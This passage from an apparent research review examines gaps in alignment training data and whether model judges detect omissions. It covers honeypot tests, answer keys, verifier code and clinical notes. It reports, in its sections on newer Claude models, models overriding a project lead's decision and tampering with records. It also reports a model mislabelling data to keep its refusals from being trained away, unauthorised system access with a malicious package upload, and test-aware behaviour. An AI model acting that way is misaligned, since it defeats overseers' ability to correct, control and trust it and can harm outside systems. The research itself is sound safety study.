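Anthropic's most efficient remedy was the difficult-advice dataset, in which the user, never the assistant, faces the dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant advises them.

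In a randomly chosen example, a security architect for a power grid asks about a rule that staff must approve any automatic defence affecting more than 10 percent of the network's capacity. The rule was introduced after an automated response cut off power to 47,000 customers. Attackers have been exploiting the approval delay, and the architect wonders whether to raise the limit to 20 or 25 percent. The assistant declines to pick a number, asks what went wrong in the earlier incident, and suggests allowing automatic action only for defences that are easy to reverse. It recommends keeping human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service.

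Claude Sonnet 4 produced the dataset with the pipeline outlined earlier. It drafted prompts, revised them, wrote responses under instructions to follow the constitution, and then rewrote each response to fit the relevant section more closely. The researchers chose Sonnet 4 over the more capable Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on versions of the dataset that each omitted one stage. Misalignment was 19 percent without the final rewriting of responses, but only 2 percent without the revision of prompts, which was within the margin of error of the full version. They credit the rewriting with a 19-fold reduction, which implies about 1 percent for the full version.

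| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Misalignment on the honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-test scenarios, filtered for refusing the bait | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-test scenarios with better-reasoned responses | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
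| Difficult advice without revised prompts | – | 2% |
| Difficult advice without rewritten responses | – | 19% |

The 19 percent result is striking because the original responses were already written under instructions to follow the constitution. The improvement came from a critic that compared each response with a specific part of the constitution and rewrote the response. Good situations and a general instruction to answer well were not enough. As in Constitutional AI, the critic did not change the set of situations.

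### Whether generalisation closes the gap

A model may learn principles from the situations in its training data and apply them to situations the data lack. If it does so reliably, a missing situation may do no harm. This is a serious objection to worrying about coverage, and the difficult-advice result is the best evidence for it.

Like the invented set of 10,000 dilemmas, the difficult-advice dataset consisted of advice, yet training on it nearly eliminated misconduct in tests where the model acted alone. It worked as well as a set of near-test scenarios 28 times its size. The model trained on it also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the automated assessment, ahead of models trained on either the smaller or the larger set of near-test scenarios. A developer who insisted on filling the empty category directly would have used far more data and got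 a worse result.

Other experiments support the objection. In one, the researchers added about 12,000 stories about AIs with good judgment and emotional balance to documents about the constitution. The stories did not target blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users. Adding them reduced blackmail and other honeypot misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. In another experiment, a large collection of documents and stories lowered a model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Models that behaved better at the start of reinforcement learning also continued to behave better throughout it.

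Kutasov and colleagues also point out that nobody can list every scenario in which a model might misbehave. A method that depends on a complete list will therefore fail, but one that teaches reasons might succeed with an incomplete list. On this view, item-level judges and critics are more useful than the support argument seems to imply, because they can improve the reasoning a model generalises from.

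The objection is right that a situation the data doesn't cover is not automatically dangerous. But the difficult-advice dataset was closer to the tests than its format suggests. Claude worked from a summary of worrying behaviour that described a model willing to take extreme action to advance its own interests. The resulting dilemmas often set a reasonable goal against human oversight, as the blackmail test did. The dataset therefore covered the value conflict that mattered, despite a large gap in the kinds of deployment it included.

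The stories were less similar to the tests, and they also helped. However, the blackmail rate was still 19 percent with the large collection that included them, which shows that generalisation can be partial. It isn't evidence that less similar data work less well, because the starting points differed.

Generalisation can also go in the wrong direction. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes versions of OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b after training on a constitution. The original model answered 8.1 percent of a set of harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems, and the trained versions answered at most 1.4 percent. But in an agent test based on Anthropic's, two of the trained versions forwarded confidential documents to an outside address, while the original declined on the same prompt. The example doesn't show how often this happens, and a small model may generalise less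 well than Claude. But it shows that a model can get better at refusing harmful requests in chat and still behave worse as an agent.

It is harder to know when generalisation has worked. Anthropic could see that advice had closed the blackmail gap because it already had a blackmail test, but there is neither training data nor a test for a situation nobody has thought of. Kutasov and colleagues' honeypots cover three specific kinds of misconduct, and their broader assessment covers a finite number of others. They acknowledge that Claude Opus 4.5's score of zero on the honeypots is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations", and that they cannot rule out harmful autonomous actions that their tests don't detect.

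### Newer Claude models

Every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 up to the publication of *Teaching Claude Why* in May 2026 scored zero on Anthropic's blackmail test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), an outside replication, found no harmful actions in 48 runs of the published blackmail and corporate-espionage scenarios on four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its favoured explanation is that the scenarios had been public long enough for every developer to address them in training, so a real test would need harder and less familiar ones.

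Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for such scenarios. In one, the project lead at a fictional AI laboratory has overruled an agent's objection to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. Several Claude models blocked or changed the experiment without permission and then told the team. Claude Opus 4.5 did this in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13 and Opus 4.8 in 5. No Claude model secretly sabotaged the experiment. In another scenario, a founder who is closing a company asks an agent to tidy records that show a suspicious payment to him. Opus 4.6 tampered with the records in 8 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.8 in 1.

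These figures show that models with a perfect blackmail score could still misbehave when the conflict took another form. They are not typical rates, because the researchers deliberately searched for failures and often adjusted a scenario to the models they were testing. They also don't establish that gaps in the training data caused the failures.

In an experiment directly relevant to item-level judging, Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", but according to the prompt, developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to behave that way. Claude Mythos Preview, from a more capable line of models, gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of calls. Its error rate on the same transcripts fell to 16.7 percent when the prompt reversed the consequences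 of the two labels. Some models wrote that they wanted to keep the refusals from being trained away.

A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7 percent, but the model gave no usable label in 75.6 percent of calls, mostly because it declined to choose. Models from other companies made far fewer errors under the original definition. However, all the transcripts concerned AI welfare or surveillance, topics the researchers chose because Claude models often treat them as morally important. For a developer who uses Claude to filter alignment data, the result means even individual verdicts may depend on what the judge expects to happen to the examples.

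Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes more serious failures outside fictional tests. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real.

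Anthropic had not anticipated this behaviour in its pre-release tests, which never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such an exercise and expects that other gaps remain.

Anthropic also left early versions of some environments out of Mythos 5's training, this time by choice. In these environments, the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of the model with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers the omission a mistake.

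A later experiment supports that judgment. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and continued training it with a broader set of alignment environments. It then measured biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The average score was about 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with more alignment environments. Training on more kinds of situations therefore seems to have improved conduct beyond what the released model's training achieved, although the evaluation used only 12 simulated scenarios.

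The newest results in the same investigation give the generalisation objection some support. Biased reasoning was lower still, at about 1.7 in Claude Opus 5 and 1.6 in Claude Mythos 5.1, even though Anthropic had not been tracking it closely before the incidents. Anthropic treats this as an example of good behaviour generalising from other changes to training. However, in a simulated version of the security exercise, Opus 5 still took at least one severely harmful action in 31 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5. The auditing model was trying to provoke such actions, and the newer models took them only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

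Such scores are harder to interpret when models are aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, evidence from inside the model suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice it made. The figure for Opus 5 was 32 percent. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

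## Answer keys: finding wrong entries and missing ones

Anthropic found the gap in Claude 4's safety data only after the models misbehaved in tests. Having a reviewer find such gaps by reading the data would take less work. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models can do this kind of review on answer keys, for which researchers can often compute the complete correct answer. Like a dataset, an answer key can contain wrong entries and lack right ones, though answer keys aren't alignment data and most of the keys in these experiments were short lists of words. Models also increasingly write the answer keys, test suites and grading rubrics used to reward other models in training.

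### Judging one word and writing the whole list

In the main experiment, each of 240 items consists of 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "ends in s". A short program can find exactly which words fit. The model does two tasks with the same words. In the judging task, it sees one word at a time and answers yes or no. In the writing task, it sees the whole list and writes out every word that fits, without reasoning first.

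Chen and colleagues score both tasks with F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose five of the 15 words contain a double letter, and the model writes four words, three of them right. Its precision is 3/4 and its recall is 3/5. F1 is twice the number of right entries divided by the combined length of the model's list and the answer key, or 2 × 3 / (4 + 5) = 0.67. A perfect list scores 1, and a list with poor precision or poor recall scores low even if the other measure is high.

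The table gives the scores for four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024. The last column is for a third task, in which the model wrote a small Python function to test whether a word fits the rule.

| Model size (parameters) | Writing the list | Judging each word | Writing the rule as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.999 |
| 7 billion | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 14 billion | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.999 |
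| 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.77 | not tested |

Larger models wrote better lists, but judging scored well above writing at every size. The same was true for lists of whole numbers with rules such as "is even", where judging scored 0.94 to 1.00 and writing scored 0.66 to 0.79. The models could state the rule, as their near-perfect code shows, but they failed when they had to apply it to a whole list in one pass.

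A low writing score does not mean that most of the errors were omissions. In one test, the 7B model wrote 5.5 words on average when the correct lists averaged 4.9, so it was adding wrong words as well as missing right ones. The answer format also affected scores. When the 72B model had to label all 15 words yes or no in a single reply, it scored 0.714, almost the same as its 0.718 when judging the words in separate calls. Requiring a verdict on every word removed nearly all of the difficulty for the largest model, but not for the smaller ones.

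In a harder version of the task, the model gets a definition but no list of candidates, and must write every word that can have that meaning. The researchers compare its answer with WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Recall rose from 23 percent for the 3B model to 58 percent for the 72B model. WordNet lacks some real synonyms, so the models' precision is better than it measures, but even the largest model left out about two fifths of the words WordNet does list.

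### Reviewing a damaged key

Chen and colleagues then tested models as reviewers. They took 240 synonym keys from WordNet, each with three to eight words, and prepared three versions of each key. One was unchanged, one had two wrong words added, and one had two correct words deleted. The wrong words were plausible, such as a more general term or an opposite. The reviewer saw the definition and the key, and could propose words to remove or add.

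| Reviewer | Added words caught | Deleted words recovered | Wrong removals per clean key | Unsupported additions per clean key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught added words six to seven times as often as they recovered deleted ones. The 72B model recovered more deleted words, but it also proposed more than five additions to the average clean key. Some of these may be real synonyms that WordNet lacks, but a developer would have to check them all.

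False alarms also made the models look better at catching wrong words than they were. The 7B model removed about two right words from each clean key, so it would have caught some of the added words just by deleting freely. Chen and colleagues calculated rates net of false alarms for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 but not for the Qwen models.

On the synonym keys, GPT-5.1 caught 86 percent of the added words and recovered 57 percent of the deleted ones, but it proposed a removal on 65 percent of the clean keys and an addition on 84 percent. Subtracting these false alarms leaves a net rate of +20 percentage points for added words and −27 for deleted words. In the same test on the word lists, GPT-5.1 was given the rule and all 15 candidates. Its net rates were +30 points for added words and +9 for deleted words, though the +9 was too small to distinguish from zero.

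This subtraction is a rough correction and probably too harsh, especially for deleted synonyms. A detection counts only if the reviewer names the exact word the researchers added or deleted, while any addition or removal on a clean key counts as a false alarm. An arbitrary addition would rarely be the right word, so the −27 does not show that GPT-5.1 was worse than guessing. But its proposed additions give little indication of which keys are incomplete, because it also proposed additions to 84 percent of complete keys.

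### Why missing entries are harder to find

Chen and colleagues explain the difference by what the reviewer can see. In one example, Qwen2.5-14B had to list words for something that serves as a model for making copies. WordNet's answers are *archetype*, *original* and *pilot*. Qwen listed the first two, along with *copy*, *master*, *prototype* and several other wrong words, but left out *pilot*. A reviewer can check the meaning of each listed word and strike out *copy*. But to find *pilot*, the reviewer has to think of it, which means repeating the task that Qwen failed. The clinical-note study in the next section, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), cites this explanation.

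Even a reviewer that judges every word correctly can't certify that an answer key is complete if it can't check every word in the language. Suppose the correct set is either *archetype* and *original*, or those two plus *pilot*. The reviewer gets the same answers in both cases unless it happens to ask about *pilot*. An auditor faces the same problem when trying to tell a dataset with a few rare examples from one with none. The argument applies equally to human reviewers and language models.

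The argument rules out certifying a key as complete, but a reviewer may still notice an omission. A reviewer who knows from outside information that the correct set has three words can tell that a key with two is incomplete, although not which word is missing. The argument also does not explain GPT-5.1's weak result on the word lists, where the reviewer could have seen and checked all 15 candidates.

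### When review only removes entries

Many review steps can only remove entries, as an item-level judge does when it filters a dataset. Suppose the correct set has ten entries, and a key contains six of them plus two wrong ones. A perfect reviewer removes the two wrong entries. Precision rises from 75 to 100 percent and F1 from 0.67 to 0.75, so the key looks better, but recall stays at 60 percent. The four remaining errors are all omissions, which further rounds of removal can't fix. If the reviewer also removes correct entries, as all three Qwen models did, recall falls.

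In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) saw such a loss with a newer model. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write criteria for grading due-diligence work, such as whether a memo states the total value of a contract. When a model then pruned the list one criterion at a time, it removed useful but uncommon criteria, and F1 fell by 0.098.

Chen and colleagues also report data from a school assessment system in which ten models wrote 43,227 test items. The key for each fill-in-the-blank item had to list every acceptable answer. Among 2,586 failed fill-in-the-blank items, an automated evaluator attributed 316 failures to answers missing from the key and 33 to wrong answers in it. The system also had models challenge their own draft keys. Over successive rounds, wrong entries became less common and omissions more common.

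The direction fits the argument, but the ratio is unreliable. A model made the diagnoses, and no person checked them independently. When it regraded the same items, it repeated only 25 percent of its fail verdicts on fill-in items. It may also have reported omissions that weren't there, as GPT-5.1 and the 72B model did with complete keys, which would inflate the ratio. Chen and colleagues treat these data only as evidence of direction.

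### Self-repair and training on flawed keys

Since the models judged better than they wrote, Chen and colleagues expected that a model could repair its own keys. They had each model write ten varied drafts, pooled all the words, and asked the same model to judge each one. The repaired keys scored 0.13, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.14 from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 0.17, 0.23, 0.19 and 0.17 for a single draft. (These appear to be scores for the synonym task, although the paper's caption names the word lists.)

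The repair failed for two reasons. The pooled drafts contained at most 55 percent of the correct words, and judging the drafts could not add the missing ones. The models were also much worse at judging their own proposals than at judging words the researchers had chosen, so they accepted many wrong ones. An alignment pipeline that generates many drafts and has the same model filter them could fail in both ways.

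To measure how much flawed keys harm training, the researchers used keys to assign rewards. A 3B model received a definition, answered with one word, and earned a reward if the word was in the key. One set of keys, written by Qwen2.5-14B, contained 51 percent of WordNet's synonyms. Training on these keys raised the share of answers that matched WordNet from 57 to 73 percent, while training on WordNet's own keys raised it to 91 percent. That comparison favours WordNet's keys, because the answers were also scored against WordNet. In a similar experiment with number puzzles, a program computed the exact answers, and the model-written keys contained 93 percent of them. Training on the model-written keys gave a result only 1.9 points lower than training on the exact ones.

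Omissions may not have caused most of this loss. Before training, about a quarter of the answers rewarded under the model-written synonym keys were wrong, while only about 11 percent of correct answers went unrewarded. The model mostly gave common words, which the keys usually included. Chen and colleagues had also predicted that training would discourage correct answers missing from the key, but they did not find this. The experiment shows that a bad key lowers accuracy, but it is weak evidence that omissions caused the loss.

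### Newer models and reasoning

Most of the models Chen and colleagues tested are old by the standards of late 2026, and they answered without reasoning. Reasoning makes a large difference on the word lists. Without it, GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 for writing and 0.93 for judging. With a low level of reasoning, it scored 0.976 and 0.984, which nearly closed the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.964 for writing and 0.999 for judging. Reasoning probably helps because it lets a model apply the rule to each word in turn before it answers. The researchers did not test reasoning on synonyms, where there is no rule to apply, or on the review task.

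They did test it on software test suites, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected values. A suite therefore defines which programs count as correct. Without reasoning, the Qwen models judged single programs well, with F1 between 0.74 and 0.90, but the suites they wrote accepted only 19 to 42 percent of the correct programs. Reasoning narrowed the gap between judging and writing from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8. It did not help GPT-5.1, whose gap went from 0.31 to 0.44, an increase within the margin of error.

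Other 2026 studies suggest that newer models still have some of this difficulty. In *HyperLogic*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 195 logic puzzles in Chinese, with reasoning at the highest setting. Listing too few or too many cases accounted for 50 to 64 percent of each model's errors. Six of the seven missed valid cases 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they added invalid ones. GPT-5.6 Sol was the exception, with 23 percent of its errors from missing cases and 27 percent from extra ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had lower error rates when the correct answer was long, so list length alone doesn't explain the best models' errors. The exact shares are less certain because a model classified the errors.

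On a harder set of 100 puzzles, no model solved more than 16 percent directly, but letting the models write and run programs raised every model's score by 17 to 40 points. The best still solved only 56 percent. Unlike in the word-list experiment, the models had to work out formal rules from long descriptions before a program could apply them.

Karkehabadi and colleagues found fewer omissions when a current model wrote the list. In a single call, GPT-5.6 Sol produced about 78 percent of the criteria that experts had written for the due-diligence tasks. That share rose to about 87 percent when the system searched in several ways, for example by going through each contract provision and then following each company or person across documents. Each new way of searching added 6 to 10 points, while generating more criteria in the same ways added at most 1.5.

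The larger loss came when the system selected which criteria to keep. It ranked them without seeing the experts' list, and its top 60 covered only 35 percent of that list. The ranking favoured criteria that resembled many others, which puts unusual ones at a disadvantage. The final test had only four tasks, and a model decided which criteria matched, so the figures are provisional. Still, they suggest that a developer who gets a model to generate a rare situation may lose it again when selecting the data.

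Rubrics are the closest of these cases to alignment data, because developers use them to reward good responses. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), judges chose the better of two responses using rubrics written by either models or people. Accuracy was 27 percentage points lower with the model-written rubrics. Models could check stated requirements but often failed to come up with unstated ones, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. The researchers selected difficult pairs, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary requests.

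### Testing with a known-correct answer

Chen and colleagues found an easy way to filter out bad test suites by running each suite on a program known to be correct and discarding any suite that rejects it. Before this check, the Qwen suites rejected 58 to 81 percent of correct programs. The suites that passed rejected at most 5 percent, but only 20 to 39 percent of the suites passed.

Many of the rest could be repaired. The most common fault was a wrong expected value, so the researchers ran the known-correct program and copied its output into the suite. This raised the share of usable suites from 21 to 69 percent for Qwen2.5-14B. The repaired suites still caught 95 percent of wrong programs, which means the model had chosen good test inputs but got the expected answers wrong. The Claude 4 data had the opposite problem, with whole kinds of situation missing.

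The remedy requires a correct program, which may be what the developer is trying to get on a new task. The repaired suites also did worse on programs from other model families, rejecting 7.5 to 16 percent of correct ones, depending on which model had written the suite.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a related job, writing programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task. All 19 models wrote checkers that were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. GPT-6 Astra's checkers rejected 95 percent of invalid solutions and accepted 67 percent of valid ones, and more reasoning effort barely changed its overall score. In detailed records for nine models, 88 to 96 percent of the wrongly rejected solutions came from checkers that rejected everything, a flaw that testing each checker on one known-correct solution would have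 exposed.

The models tested their own checkers, but not well enough. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted tools and left out a harmless one for looking up a customer's past disputes. Its own trial solution never used that tool and never fully passed the checker, but the model submitted the checker anyway. The checker rejected all nine valid solutions. In other cases the trial solutions passed, but only because they relied on the same mistaken assumption as the checker. A good test of a checker therefore has to differ from what the model would write for itself.

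### Rules and probes for alignment data

None of these experiments used self-generated alignment data, so applying their results to it is an inference. Omissions were easy to fix in the word-list task because it had a rule that decided every case and a list of candidates to apply it to. Alignment data has neither. A constitution helps a judge decide whether a response is good, but it does not list the situations that the dataset should contain.

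The nearest equivalent to a compact rule is probably a set of dimensions along which situations vary, such as whether the assistant has tools, whether anyone is watching, and which values conflict. A program could list every combination, and a model could label each example with its combination, which would make empty combinations easy to see. This would have exposed the lack of tool use in the Claude 4 data, but only if someone had included tools as a dimension, and no rule exists for choosing the dimensions.

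A developer could use a known-correct probe to test either the judge or the dataset. To test the judge, they could give it a good answer unlike those the generator usually writes, such as one that treats caring for an ageing parent as a duty the whole family shares. If the judge rejects it, filtering is probably narrowing the data. To test the dataset, they could take a situation from an incident report or a real user's request, keep it from the generator, and check whether the dataset contains anything like it.

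When a developer probes a dataset for a particular situation, its absence reveals a gap, but its presence is weaker evidence that the dataset is complete. Suppose a dataset covers 60 percent of the situations it should. Five random probes would all find a match only about 8 percent of the time (0.6^5), so they would usually reveal the gap. At 99 percent coverage, all five would find a match 95 percent of the time. Real probes would not be random, because people tend to think of well-known incidents, which developers have often already covered. A test suite that accepted one correct program usually accepted the others, but there is no comparable reason to expect a dataset that contains one important situation to contain the rest.

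## Clinical notes: finding facts that were left out

The reviewers in the answer-key experiments often had to think of the missing entry themselves. Finding omissions should be easier in clinical notes, because a transcript of what the doctor and patient said contains the missing material. Language models still overlook most omissions when they compare a note with its transcript and give one overall verdict, but they find more when they check the note fact by fact.

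### Comparing a text with its original

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler version of the task. They gave 14 language models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. A short program could find every deletion by comparing the two versions line by line.

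The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged an F1 score of 71 out of 100, and the weakest, Mixtral, averaged 15. Pull requests were hardest, and no model scored above 40 on them. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can keep copying from the original across a long gap, while scattered gaps keep interrupting it.

Three of the models also did the reverse task, finding lines from Harry Potter that the researchers had inserted into the poems and pull requests. The models scored about 99 on the poems and at least 86 on the pull requests. Their scores for finding deletions were 57 percent lower on average.

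That comparison exaggerates the difference, because a line about Harry Potter stands out in code even to a reader who never looks at the original. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used insertions that matched the documents, such as invented code in pull requests. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still found nearly all the lines inserted into pull requests, but were far from perfect at finding deleted ones.

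### Why deletions are harder to see

Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss omissions because of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most language models. As a model processes text, attention determines how much it draws on each earlier piece. The model can draw on a line that was inserted into a copy, but a deleted line leaves nothing in the copy to draw on.

To test this, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67 to 83, GPT-4.1-mini's from 36 to 52, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40 to 62. A row of underscores also raised scores, but by less.

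The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not measure attention directly, and markers that show where the gaps are and how many there are would help any reader. Tong and colleagues also found that adding a space near the start of each long run of characters in code improved all three models' detection of deleted lines. Part of the difficulty with pull requests may come from how models split up dense code. Markers can't fix the problem in practice, because a reviewer would have to find a gap before marking it.

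Of the three newer models that Tong and colleagues studied most closely, GPT-5.2 scored highest on most tests. Reasoning consistently helped it find deleted lines in legal documents, but mostly did not help Gemini 3.0 Flash.

None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, and the leaderboard on AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists only the models from the original study. A current model that can run code could compare the files with a program, but that works only when the omission is a deleted line. A clinical note paraphrases and condenses a conversation, so most of the transcript's wording is missing from even a perfect note.

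### Making a note with a known omission

AI scribes listen to medical consultations and draft the notes. In three published audits, omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of the errors in the notes. The usual automatic check is a judge model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tests how well these judges find omissions.

The researchers needed notes from which a particular fact was certainly missing. They could not treat clinicians' own notes as complete, because an audit by language models found material discrepancies with the transcript in all 98 notes they examined, about 7 to 11 per note on average. They therefore built the test from the transcripts:

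1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note. In a blind check, it recovered 646 of 650 facts that human authors had written down for the same consultations.
2. Three model critics audited the list, and the researchers used it to repair the original note. This gave them a clean version.
3. They removed one fact from a copy of the clean note. A panel of models from different families checked that the removal had worked and that the note still read naturally.
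4. In other copies, they added a false statement or altered a true one, to compare omissions with errors of commission.

Facts were hard to remove completely. About a third appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the panel's check. The final test set had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an error of commission and 112 clean notes. In 57 of the omission notes, the fact was missing from its main place but still fully stated elsewhere.

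### Asking for one overall verdict

The researchers first tested eight versions of a judge that read the whole note and gave one verdict or score. They measured how often the judge scored a flawed note below its clean version, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance. The versions got 0.79 to 0.94 on errors of commission and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

The lowest omission scores are unsurprising, since four of the versions were told only to check that the transcript supported the note's claims. But the four that were also told to look for missing information scored only 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions.

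In practice, a judge must decide whether to flag a single note without a clean version for comparison. The version of the judge that best told the pairs apart flagged 8.3 percent of notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of clean notes, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A yes-or-no version of the judge flagged 42 percent of notes with an omission, but also 32 percent of clean notes.

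Rewording the prompt, combining eight answers and searching automatically for better prompts did not make this kind of judge usable at the same settings. One judge, already in commercial use, was instructed not to count omissions as errors, but deleting that instruction did not help. Telling the judge to report clinically significant omissions raised detection from 13 to 26 percent without increasing false alarms, but the judge still flagged 12 percent of clean notes.

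The choice of model made more difference. The main experiments used a GPT-family judge without reasoning. A Gemini judge given one of the same prompts caught 20 percent of notes with an omission and flagged only 2 percent of clean notes. It was still much better at detecting errors of commission, scoring 0.96 on them and 0.68 on omissions. Letting the GPT judge reason raised its omission score from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of notes, but its commission score rose too, so the gap remained.

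### Turning absence into presence

"Is anything missing from this note?" gives a judge nothing specific to look for. "Does this note record the patient's clindamycin allergy?" does, and the judge can answer it by searching the note. The remedy replaces the first question with many questions of the second kind:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per note. It never sees the note, so the note's omissions can't influence the list.
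2. A second model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A judge takes each fact in turn and decides whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all.
4. The system looks again at any fact the judge marked absent.
5. It flags the note if a critical fact is absent, and names the fact.

This method caught 24.6 percent of notes with an omission and 39.7 percent of those where the missing fact was critical. It flagged 2.7 percent of clean notes.

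The researchers also tried a method that needs only one model call, with a single prompt telling the model to list the facts and check them. The prompt, which came from an automatic search, worked well only when the model had room to reason. It caught 36.9 percent of notes with an omission and flagged 6.2 percent of clean notes, but it gave a score without naming the missing fact.

Giving a judge the list of facts is not enough. On the smaller set, a judge that read the list but still gave one overall score improved from 0.57 to 0.63 on omissions. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list raised the score to 0.79.

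The system also has to use those verdicts individually. Clean notes contained an average of 95.3 percent of the listed facts, and notes with an omission contained 92.9 percent. The difference is small because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes a note's percentage. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1 percent, a cutoff on that percentage caught 7.6 percent of notes with an omission, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6 percent.

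The test may favour this method, because the researchers also built the test notes from lists of facts. They respond with three results. A simpler fact-by-fact checker with its own prompts and a different model for listing facts scored about as well on omissions. In the blind check, the model's lists included nearly all the facts that people had written down before the method existed. A physician who judged ten notes on which the method and the best overall judge disagreed sided with the method every time. But the physician was one of the researchers, who build evaluation tools commercially, so an outside test would be more convincing.

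### What the method costs

The separate checks cost about 45 cents a note when each consultation has one note, compared with about 5 cents for the single call and half a cent for a simple judge. They are also worse at finding false statements. Scoring a note by how many of the listed facts it contained gave only 0.66 on errors of commission, because adding a false statement doesn't remove any true ones. The single call scored 0.98. A developer who used the separate checks would still need an ordinary judge alongside them.

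Neither method did well when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the separate checks caught none and the single call caught four. Whether these count as misses depends partly on what counts as an omission, since a doctor who read the whole note could usually still find the fact.

The larger problem appeared when the researchers tried the methods on notes from three commercial scribes. The consultations were simulated, but the scribes made the omissions themselves. A panel of models verified an omission in 87 of the 261 notes, and the other 174 had no verified error.

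| Method | Test notes with an omission flagged | Clean test notes flagged | Scribe notes with an omission flagged | Scribe notes with no verified error flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| List and check in one call | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both fact-checking methods caught more omissions but flagged far too many of the other notes. Some of these flags were probably correct, because the scribes' notes were less complete than the test notes and the panel had not found everything. The separate checks marked 2.0 facts absent per scribe note and 1.1 per test note. When they flagged a note with a verified omission, they identified the same missing fact as the panel about three-quarters of the time, based on a rough comparison of wording.

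A stricter cutoff made the single call usable again. It caught 32.2 percent of the notes with omissions and flagged 5.2 percent of the others. The best overall judge caught slightly fewer, at nearly twice that false-alarm rate. The researchers did not adjust the separate checks this way, so it isn't clear how well they would work at an acceptable false-alarm rate. A developer would need to set the cutoff using notes from the scribe being used, because the single call's false-alarm rate at the original cutoff ranged from 30 to 71 percent across the three products.

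### How physicians compare

Unlike LLM judges, people may catch omissions as readily as other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review them. The physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

This is one study of a different task, and it did not test physicians on notes they had written. The physicians missed at least two thirds of each kind of error, so the study also doesn't suggest that they are a reliable safeguard. Their detection rate for omissions was close to that of the two fact-checking methods on the constructed notes.

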